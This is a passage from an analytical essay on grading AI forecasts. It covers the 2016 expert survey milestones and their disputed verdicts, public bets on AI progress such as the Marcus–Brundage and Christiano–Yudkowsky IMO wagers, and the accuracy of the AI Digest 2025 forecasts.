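| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The summaries of the two versions differ from these figures by 0.01 in places. Applying the stated method to the published forecasts gives smaller gaps, with 0.24 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner. The experts' own dates still do best, so the experts were not generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about this period.

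It is less clear that the experts knew which milestones would come first. Someone who also expected 9 milestones to be met, but had no idea which ones, would have given each of the 32 a 28% chance and scored 0.216. The experts scored 0.213 before rounding.

The experts ranked the milestones fairly well but were too confident about the unlikely ones. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually down.

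| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

Rounding down, which Levermore thought was unfair to the experts, seems to have made hardly any difference, since interpolating linearly between each milestone's three dates to get the probability at five and a half years gives a score of 0.216.

### Six disputed verdicts

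AI Impacts described these tasks as "relatively well specified" in *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), and they were, compared with most predictions about AI. But informed readers disagreed with several verdicts as soon as the grading appeared.

The StarCraft milestone requires a program to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, given a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a level above 99.8% of human players in 2019, and Levermore at first counted the milestone as met. He reversed this decision because AlphaStar could beat many professionals but not the very best. AlphaStar also didn't work from a video of the screen.

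Someone could still argue that the task was feasible, because a program with no limit on how fast it acts might well beat anyone. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, since beating people through speed alone would prove little. Grace's draft of the milestone had included "a human-like limit on moves per second", but the final wording left it out. A judge therefore has to decide whether to restore a condition that the team had removed.

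For speech transcription, the standard was a "typical human" listening to varied accents in a noisy place. One reader objected that OpenAI's Whisper was not as good as the best human transcribers, which is true, but the milestone doesn't require that. Levermore reasoned that Whisper must match a typical person because OpenAI had found it close to professional transcribers. This is plausible, but another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording and thought most people would have done better.

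The Python milestone asks for code that sorts a list, from a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by a method called quicksort. OpenAI's Codex could write such code easily, but it had been trained on huge amounts of public code, including many copies of quicksort. A researcher at AI Impacts thought this disqualified it. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives with the task, and pointed out that a StarCraft program may also train on more than a video of the screen. The stricter reading fits the milestone's purpose better, because a system already trained on quicksort doesn't have to work it out from the examples. The dispute arose because few people in 2016 expected one model to be trained on most of the world's public code, and the wording didn't cover that case.

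The history essay had to "receive high grades" and get past plagiarism detectors. One teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or less. A reader had ChatGPT answer the survey's sample question, about whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave that essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore ruled the milestone unmet. He thought GPT-4 would probably meet it, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after his cut-off date. OpenAI must have had the model in February, so the task was probably already feasible under the survey's definition.

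The translation milestone required AI to translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but not a trained translator. After a few quick tests, a reader thought ChatGPT had met it. Levermore disagreed, though neither had much evidence; his view rested partly on three bilingual friends who thought they translated web pages better than AI.

The other verdict that changed may be the weakest. The milestone requires an AI to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, so that the explanation "feels concise and complete to a layman". Levermore changed the verdict to "met" after ChatGPT explained its own moves in Scrabble and described what it imagined another program was doing in an Atari game. ChatGPT had no access to that program's reasons, but the wording requires only that a layman find the explanation satisfying, so a convincing made-up explanation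 would pass.

### What one verdict is worth

The Brier score makes it easy to work out how much a disputed verdict matters. A milestone forecast at probability p adds (1 − p)² to the total if AI met it and p² if it did not. Changing the verdict from met to unmet therefore changes the total by

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

and changes the score by (2p − 1)/N. A change from unmet to met has the opposite effect.

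The StarCraft forecast was 50%, so reversing that verdict changed the score by (2 × 0.5 − 1)/32, which is zero. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so changing that milestone from unmet to met added (1 − 2 × 0.1)/32, or 0.025, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.19 to 0.21.

| Milestone | Disputed point | Verdict | Forecast | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | Who "the best" players are | Unmet | 50% | None |
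| Explaining moves | Whether a plausible story is enough | Met | 10% | −0.025 |
| Transcription | How good a typical person is | Met | 10% | −0.025 |
| Python code | What "given" covers | Met | 10% | −0.025 |
| History essay | What a high grade is, and when GPT-4 counts | Unmet | 10% | +0.025 |
| Translation | How good an untrained bilingual is | Unmet | 10% | +0.025 |

If a judge rules all five of the 10% milestones unmet, the experts score 0.14, which is quite good. If the judge rules all five met, they score 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. Reasonable people defend both verdicts, so the score depends heavily on who does the grading. Levermore acknowledged this and gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met.

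The experts had thought these five milestones unlikely, so stricter grading makes their forecasts look more accurate. Someone who wanted to defend the experts' more distant predictions, such as the one for human-level AI, would have a reason to grade AI harshly.

### Angry Birds and the meaning of "feasible"

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The milestone was for an AI to play new levels better than the best humans. Apart from poker, it was the milestone the experts expected soonest. They gave it a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six. By early 2023, no AI had done it.

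The most likely reason is that no leading laboratory seriously tried. An annual competition for Angry Birds programs already existed, so some people were working on the problem, but a victory would have brought a large company little money or prestige. Large companies chose Go and StarCraft instead. The 2019 group of forecasters would call this lack of effort a trivial pathway to a "no".

The survey's definition was meant to deal with such cases by asking respondents to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do the task. That made the forecasts more useful but nearly impossible to grade. A judge can tell that a task was feasible if AI has done it, but can only guess if nobody has tried. Levermore therefore counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved, so the experts may have been right about Angry Birds without getting credit for it. He acknowledged that this made his total too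 low.

Angry Birds is the survey's best-known miss, but its verdict did not affect the experts' score in this grading. The 90% date was half a year too late to count, so the forecast was rounded down to 50%, and a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the milestone was met. Without rounding, the forecast would be about 80%, and changing the verdict from unmet to met would improve the experts' score by 0.019.

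### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought AI had already done them, so that they could compare answers over time.

Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* and agreed with Levermore on every milestone except the history essay, which he counted as met in 2023. The 2022 answers were much worse than the 2016 ones. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. They expected the Python milestone and one on sorting unfamiliar images in 2025, but Alexander judged that AI had met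 both in 2021.

Respondents may have assumed that every milestone on the list was still unmet, but that can't explain their errors about milestones that AI was about to meet. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The milestone they expected soonest was again Angry Birds. Across the whole list, the order in which they expected AI to meet the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

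Alexander suspects that people forecast milestones by choosing a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the current date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical expected date moved three years later. It would not have moved if everyone had stuck to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same number of years. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard problem would have looked like a good forecaster in 2016 but a poor one in 2022. This is a good reason not to make too much of the first survey's score, since we can't tell from a single round of forecasts whether people had foresight or a habit that happened to suit the period.

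Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. But Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and respondents still expected 15 of them later than the original group had.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, for a total of 39. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tested the new questions in several rounds of interviews with computer-science students and others. The new tasks were:

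- fine-tuning an open-source language model
- replicating a published machine-learning study
- carrying out such a study and writing the paper
- finding and fixing a security flaw in widely used software
- building a website that takes payments
- wiring a new house
- solving a long-standing problem in mathematics

None of the seven new tasks is a game, and three are about AI research itself. As in 2016, the list reflected the field's interests. Keeping the old tasks was a sensible precaution, because anyone can see which tasks the team added and calculate results without them.

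All seven new tasks also require the AI to work without further human input, which the 2016 wording seldom mentioned. This wording is better, but grading still requires judgement. The list of mathematical problems includes the Millennium Prize Problems, and respondents expected AI to solve one about 20 years after it could write a bestseller. Claude solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, as Williams reports. That meets the milestone only if the steering Levent Alpöge describes in his announcement of the proof doesn't count as "more input from humans".

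### Questions that can resolve as ambiguous

The survey team wrote milestones for people to forecast and left the grading to anyone who wanted to do it. Metaculus, by contrast, has written resolution criteria for each question and staff who apply them, but this does not always produce an answer. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions (62%) in its AI tournament had resolved unambiguously. The other 42 were either still unresolved or had ended without a clear yes or no.

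One question resolved as "ambiguous" even though it concerned a test with definite right answers and a numerical score. The test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, measures whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", for example, "it" is the cup, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the box.

Levermore judged each of the 32 milestones true or false. An "ambiguous" option would have been more honest for some of them, but it would also have changed the result. The experts' score is 0.21 on the full list and 0.16 without the five disputed 10% milestones. A judge who can void questions can therefore influence a score as much as one who has to decide them all. A good record should show how many questions the judge voided and why.

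Metaculus' AI forecasts are informative. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula on both groups of questions, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on AI. He points out that AI may be harder to predict, or the site may have chosen harder AI questions.

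### The ten-year forecasts

The ten-year forecasts from the 2016 survey ran to June 2026. If graders allow another year for a laboratory to do what is feasible, as Levermore did, they can grade these forecasts from June 2027.

Graders will first have to choose which forecasts to grade. Respondents who gave dates expected about 18 of the 32 milestones within ten years, if their answers are interpolated in the same way as before. Those who gave probabilities expected about 13. The two groups were random halves of the same sample answering what is logically the same question, so there is no reason to treat either figure as the better measure of what the experts thought. If 13 milestones were met in that time, the forecasts given as probabilities would look accurate and those given as dates would look too optimistic by about five milestones.

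The experts' forecasts will probably prove least accurate in mathematics. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition within ten years at 5%. A milestone counts as "feasible" if at least one leading laboratory could build such a system, and that would be hard to dispute after Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

They also gave 5% to proving theorems that are publishable in top journals. The AI must do this "routinely and autonomously" and must also come up with the theorems. The Riemann proof isn't enough, since Bernhard Riemann supplied the conjecture and Alpöge, by his own account, steered Claude's work on the proof. A grader will need evidence from other results and will have to decide how often counts as "routinely". At a forecast of 5%, this decision will change the score by 0.9/32, or 0.028, which is more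 than the whole revision of 2023.

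## Bets in which opponents agree on the milestones

AI Impacts chose the 32 survey milestones by itself, so anyone who dislikes the results can blame the list. In a bet, two people who disagree about AI have to accept the same list. Each has a reason to reject milestones that favour the other and to look for loopholes before agreeing.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a well-known critic of generative AI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, expects rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), they announced a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

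All ten tasks come from Marcus. In an earlier article (Marcus, 2022), he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet under which AI would have to meet at least three of five conditions to count as AGI. He proposed further tasks in two essays in 2023 and 2024, one about general intelligence and one about matching the most capable humans. The ten-task bet draws on these two essays but leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because neither party to it wanted the result to depend on advances in hardware.

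Marcus, a sceptic, wrote the list, so he could hardly complain that the tasks were too easy if Brundage won. A win for Marcus would be easier to dismiss, because AI could transform office work without writing a great novel.

The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, but the public evidence suggests roughly the following.

| Task | State in December 2026 | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
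| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Disputed | How to test whether AI knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Very probably done | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Disputed | What is "engaging", and which errors are "obvious" |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Disputed | Which games, and what their "basics" are |
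| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Disputed | Whether one invented case in a thousand briefs is a failure |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputed | How to show that a long program has no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | No agreed example | Who decides the calibre |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No agreed example | Who decides the calibre |
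| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Disputed | Whether mathematics counts, and how much human help is too much |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably done | How much background reading the AI may need |

The proof task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to 20 papers that rely on mathematics already, or nearly, available in formal libraries, and required success on all 20. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already computer-checkable, so the best systems can probably handle 20 ordinary papers. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do the novel task by the end of 2025, but could not do any four of the ten tasks.

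The film milestone is harder to predict. Misread images accounted for most of the models' errors on Humanity's First Exam, and following a plot twist can depend on noticing a character's glance. There is also little evidence on games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old, but Marcus and Brundage's milestone covers almost any new game.

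The result of the legal task depends heavily on one clause of the bet, which covers what is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A team with that budget could probably build a system that checks every citation against a database, even though courts have penalised many lawyers for filing briefs with cases that AI invented. Marcus and Brundage included the clause so that AI wouldn't fail a task merely because nobody had tried it, as happened with Angry Birds. As a result, judges may have to guess what a team could have built.

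To win, Brundage needs a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery as well as the seven tasks that don't mention a prize. Judges are most likely to disagree on the three prize tasks. A generous judge could accept the other seven and count the Riemann proof as the discovery, in which case Brundage has already won. A strict judge might accept only the novel and proof tasks. His score could therefore range from two to eight out of ten, which is proportionally much wider than Levermore's range of 7 to 15 out of 32. The two men will choose the panel of judges together and have given it "broad discretion", so their choice of judges may matter as much as the list of tasks.

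### Seven events by January 2026

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who research AI forecasting, thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

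A reader called Tomás B. accepted the 2026 bet, with each side staking $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

| Event | State on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Doubtful, because some official answers are wrong |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Not shown |
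| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Unclear, because developers had moved to other tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Not shown |
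| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown |

OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH in September 2024, and two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Under the literal terms of the bet, these two results were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose almost six months before the deadline.

They had paid long before then. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that any of the seven events had occurred. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% in every subject. Barnett expected to lose anyway, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

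In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, so even a virologist who answered every question correctly might well score under 80% against the official answers. Neither side of Matthew and Tamay's bet on longer AI timelines seems to have known about these errors in 2022. In February 2025, traders on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

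The early concessions were generous, but they left the criteria largely untested. Nobody ever had to use the rules Barnett and Besiroglu had written for adjusting the cost of computing for falling prices, or the blog post they had picked to settle how long people take to load and unload a dishwasher.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, attempt three problems in each of two sessions lasting four and a half hours. Every problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. In 2025, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold.

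Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive suddenly or through gradual, visible progress. In late 2021 they looked for a nearer event on which their forecasts differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) records the bet they made on the International Mathematical Olympiad, with only their reputations at stake. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving a contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no figure.

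Christiano later stated the conditions on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the system before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had to keep to the students' time limits and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but it could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible.

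In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that they took up to three days on some problems, so they would not have met these conditions even with another point.

The deadline remained ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant a system built before the July 2025 contest. Traders argued about whether a model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems afterwards, until Christiano replied on the market's page that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

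In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

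*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes at length the mathematician Terence Tao, who declined to comment on results that companies reported themselves without disclosing their methods beforehand. He pointed out that a team of students would do much better if they had more time or could work together, or if their leader submitted only the best answers and quietly withdrew after a bad day. Christiano's conditions addressed several of these possibilities in advance, and because Google's result was official, the bet didn't depend on OpenAI's self-reported one. Christiano accepted that AI had won gold, and the market resolved to "yes".

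Agreeing on what the medal meant was harder. In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He also said he would change his mind less if AI won without solving the hardest problems. That is what happened, so *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the outcome of the bet less than clear-cut.

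Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five problems the models solved rated 25 or below on a difficulty scale compiled by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, while the sixth rated 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 and another rated 40. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability, since the models produced five complete proofs with a single submission each.

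Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* raised this concern before the contest, warning that an AI gold would mean very different things depending on whether the problems suited AI. It did count a medal for a language model as a sign of improvement, and both companies' systems were language models. The medal met the milestone Christiano and Yudkowsky had chosen, but it was weaker evidence of new ability than they could have known when they chose it.

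### What a win shows at lopsided odds

Someone who risks a stake s to win a prize w breaks even, on average, if their chance of winning is

p = s / (s + w)

A person who cares only about the money should accept the bet if they think their chance is higher than this.

| Bettor | Risks | To win | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Marcus | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
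| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% |
| Helm-Burger, 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |

Brundage's side of the bet makes sense only for someone very confident of winning, but someone who expected to lose could still reasonably take Marcus's. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Barnett put his chance of winning the 2030 bet at under 50%, but he needed only a 25% chance to break even.

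For the same reason, people who declined Barnett and Besiroglu's offer were not admitting that the LessWrong post was wrong. The post put the chance of dangerous AI at over 30%, but anyone taking the bet needed to be more than 50% or 75% sure of two events on the list. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so someone worried about AGI should have thought them much more likely than 30%. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on what AI must be able to do to be dangerous, and one reader objected that AI could seize power without being able to wash dishes.

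To see how much a win should change an onlooker's mind, compare the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had (16% against 8%). Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, because log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. Had there been no gold, he would have earned only

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

An onlooker who initially trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If Christiano had won, the ratio would have been only about 1.1 to 1 in his favour, so he would have needed about eight such wins to match Yudkowsky's one. This was fair, since both expected Christiano to win. Christiano cautioned that neither of them had studied the question carefully, so onlookers could reasonably change their minds less than the formula implies.

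Brundage's bet should be more informative. In early 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If Brundage's own figure was 91%, which is only a guess, a win would favour his view over theirs by 0.91/0.17, or about 5 to 1, and a loss would favour theirs by 0.83/0.09, or about 9 to 1. Either result would be informative because the forecasts are so far apart. Both men have pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner only decides where the money goes.

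### Where opposition fails as a safeguard

Opponents tend to choose milestones they can both judge, which may not capture what they disagree about. Barnett said he and Besiroglu used mostly benchmarks because these were fairly neutral between people who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one. But he also saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, and nothing on their list measured it.

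Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty. They considered betting on whether the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world. Under Christiano's proposed terms, Yudkowsky could have won only when the end was already close. Christiano admitted that the Olympiad had little bearing on their deeper disagreements, and that he had never worked in the field. Betting money raises a similar problem. A person who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has little use for winnings paid in 2030, and even an optimist might prefer a savings account to locking up $1,500 for almost eight years to gain $500.

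Opponents can also overlook the same evidence. When a new model did far better on MATH in the summer of 2022, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. The earlier record of 6.9% had made the benchmark look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. Anyone could have checked this before the bet. Barnett later decided that he had been right about only one of the seven events, the dishes, and was surprised that so few people had bet against him.

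Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal was unlikely. A reader who put the chance at 30% in the comments gave the actual outcome almost twice the probability that Yudkowsky did. A bet shows which of two people was less wrong, so it helps to compare both with a third forecast.

Letting an opponent choose which forecast to bet on can also introduce bias. Christiano blamed his low forecast partly on "adverse selection", since Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he disagreed with most. If someone makes twenty forecasts with random errors and an opponent challenges the one that looks worst, its error will usually be larger than average, just as the best result among twenty benchmarks usually benefits from luck. Losing that bet is therefore weaker evidence about the other nineteen forecasts than it seems.

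Opponents who agree on a milestone can still disagree about what reaching it means. Barnett thought the rapid progress on MATH mainly showed that the benchmark was easy. After he conceded, a reader argued that he should accept the original post's timeline, which implied dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, but he thought regulation, war or other setbacks could still delay it for a long time.

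Christiano wrote down how far each result would change his mind. Marcus and Brundage did so for only one outcome. They agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI is general, but they don't say what success on seven would mean. AI would reach seven if it could do everything on their list except the three tasks that mention a prize.

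## Forecasting 2025 and 2026: benchmark scores and real-world indicators

Other forecasters, like Barnett and Besiroglu, underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. Steinhardt and the forecasters on Metaculus then made predictions for June 2023, which were much closer.

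Later surveys have added questions about revenue, public opinion and dangerous abilities. These matter more than test scores but have been harder to predict and grade.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where they thought AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the questions and the background figures that respondents saw. Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to become extremely powerful soon.

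Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the questions as tracking one view of AI risk, in which AI will automate AI research, its abilities will then surge, and people may lose control of it. About half the survey therefore covers benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covers dangerous abilities, revenue and public concern. It is reasonable for people who fear this sequence of events to track its steps, but someone who expects AI to matter mainly through medicine or schools would have chosen quite different questions.

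Many respondents shared the organisers' outlook. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
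| SWE-bench Verified: programming tasks | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

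Epoch AI concludes that the median forecast was mostly right about the benchmarks. That conclusion is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, roughly fair for SWE-bench Verified, and less convincing for OSWorld. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it thought the outcome was 66.3%, but it later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which roughly doubled the error from about 6 points to almost 13.

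The median forecast for FrontierMath was so accurate partly because of when people answered the survey. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The overall median fell between the two groups, almost exactly on the outcome. It would have been much less accurate with a different mix of early and late respondents.

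Several outcomes also come from slightly different tests than the ones the organisers had named. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the score of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of them. Rival models that nobody had tested might have done better. For Cybench, the organisers had sensibly fixed the 40 tasks as published in August 2024. According to a post in Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), the winning score was 32 out of 39, because Anthropic had set up only 39 of the tasks. The missing task can't have mattered much, since the full set would have given either 80% or 82.5%. OSWorld is more of a problem, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

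### Scores, revenue and public concern

Forecasters had useful information for predicting benchmark scores, including recent results, the maximum possible score, and the fact that AI companies were working to raise some of the scores. Many reasoned that companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range, so they predicted a score close to 90%, which turned out to be slightly too early.

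The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Many respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Respondents also started from an outdated record. The organisers told them it was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model.

An outdated starting value also affected the revenue question. The $4.7 billion that respondents saw included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was already about $6.4 billion. The final figure was 1.9 times the median forecast, and this gap splits into two parts:

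30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

Here 3.4 is the growth that the median forecast implied from the outdated starting value, and 4.75 is the actual growth from the better one. In proportional terms, about half of the error came from the organisers' outdated starting value and about half from growth that hardly anyone expected. A forecaster who predicted the growth perfectly but used the survey's starting value would still have been more than a quarter too low.

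Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time for the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

By contrast, respondents overestimated the rise in public concern. The median respondent expected it to more than quadruple, to 2%, but it rose only slightly. The measure comes from monthly Gallup polls, and the question gave a deadline without specifying which months to average. Epoch AI uses an average of about 0.6%, while Cotra gives 1% for December 2025 alone. The forecast was too high by either figure, but the size of the error depends considerably on the period chosen.

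These results are a reason not to rely on benchmarks as indicators of AI's effects. The median forecast was close on three of the five benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half, so knowing the scores a year early would probably not have helped forecasters much in predicting revenue. Cotra, who finished third among the forecasters, found she had been too optimistic about most of the scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. These errors are the opposite of what one would expect from the common claim that AI impresses on tests but disappoints in use. A benchmark could still become a useful indicator of revenue, but someone would first have to measure how the two move together over several years, and that relationship may change.

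Benchmark scores also did not show which view of AI's future was more accurate. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the research-related benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. People can expect the same scores but disagree about how much they matter. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts "naively" suggest that the world is on track for such machines in 2030, the respondents' median date. By the same reasoning, the later group's accuracy suggests a later date.

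### The removed persuasion category

Four of the survey's questions relied on OpenAI's own risk ratings. Under its 2023 *Preparedness Framework*, the company rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
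| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework and stopped rating persuasion. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse. This may have been a sensible policy, but the survey's question, though clear, depended on OpenAI's scale and could no longer be settled.

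The new framework also changed how OpenAI tracked biological and chemical threats. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected to void that question too. They later settled it as "yes", and Epoch AI's analysis explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which included giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. The decision is defensible, but it makes a large difference to the forecasters' record. With only the questions on cybersecurity and autonomy, the Brier score of the median forecasts is

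(0.40² + 0.35²) / 2 ≈ 0.14

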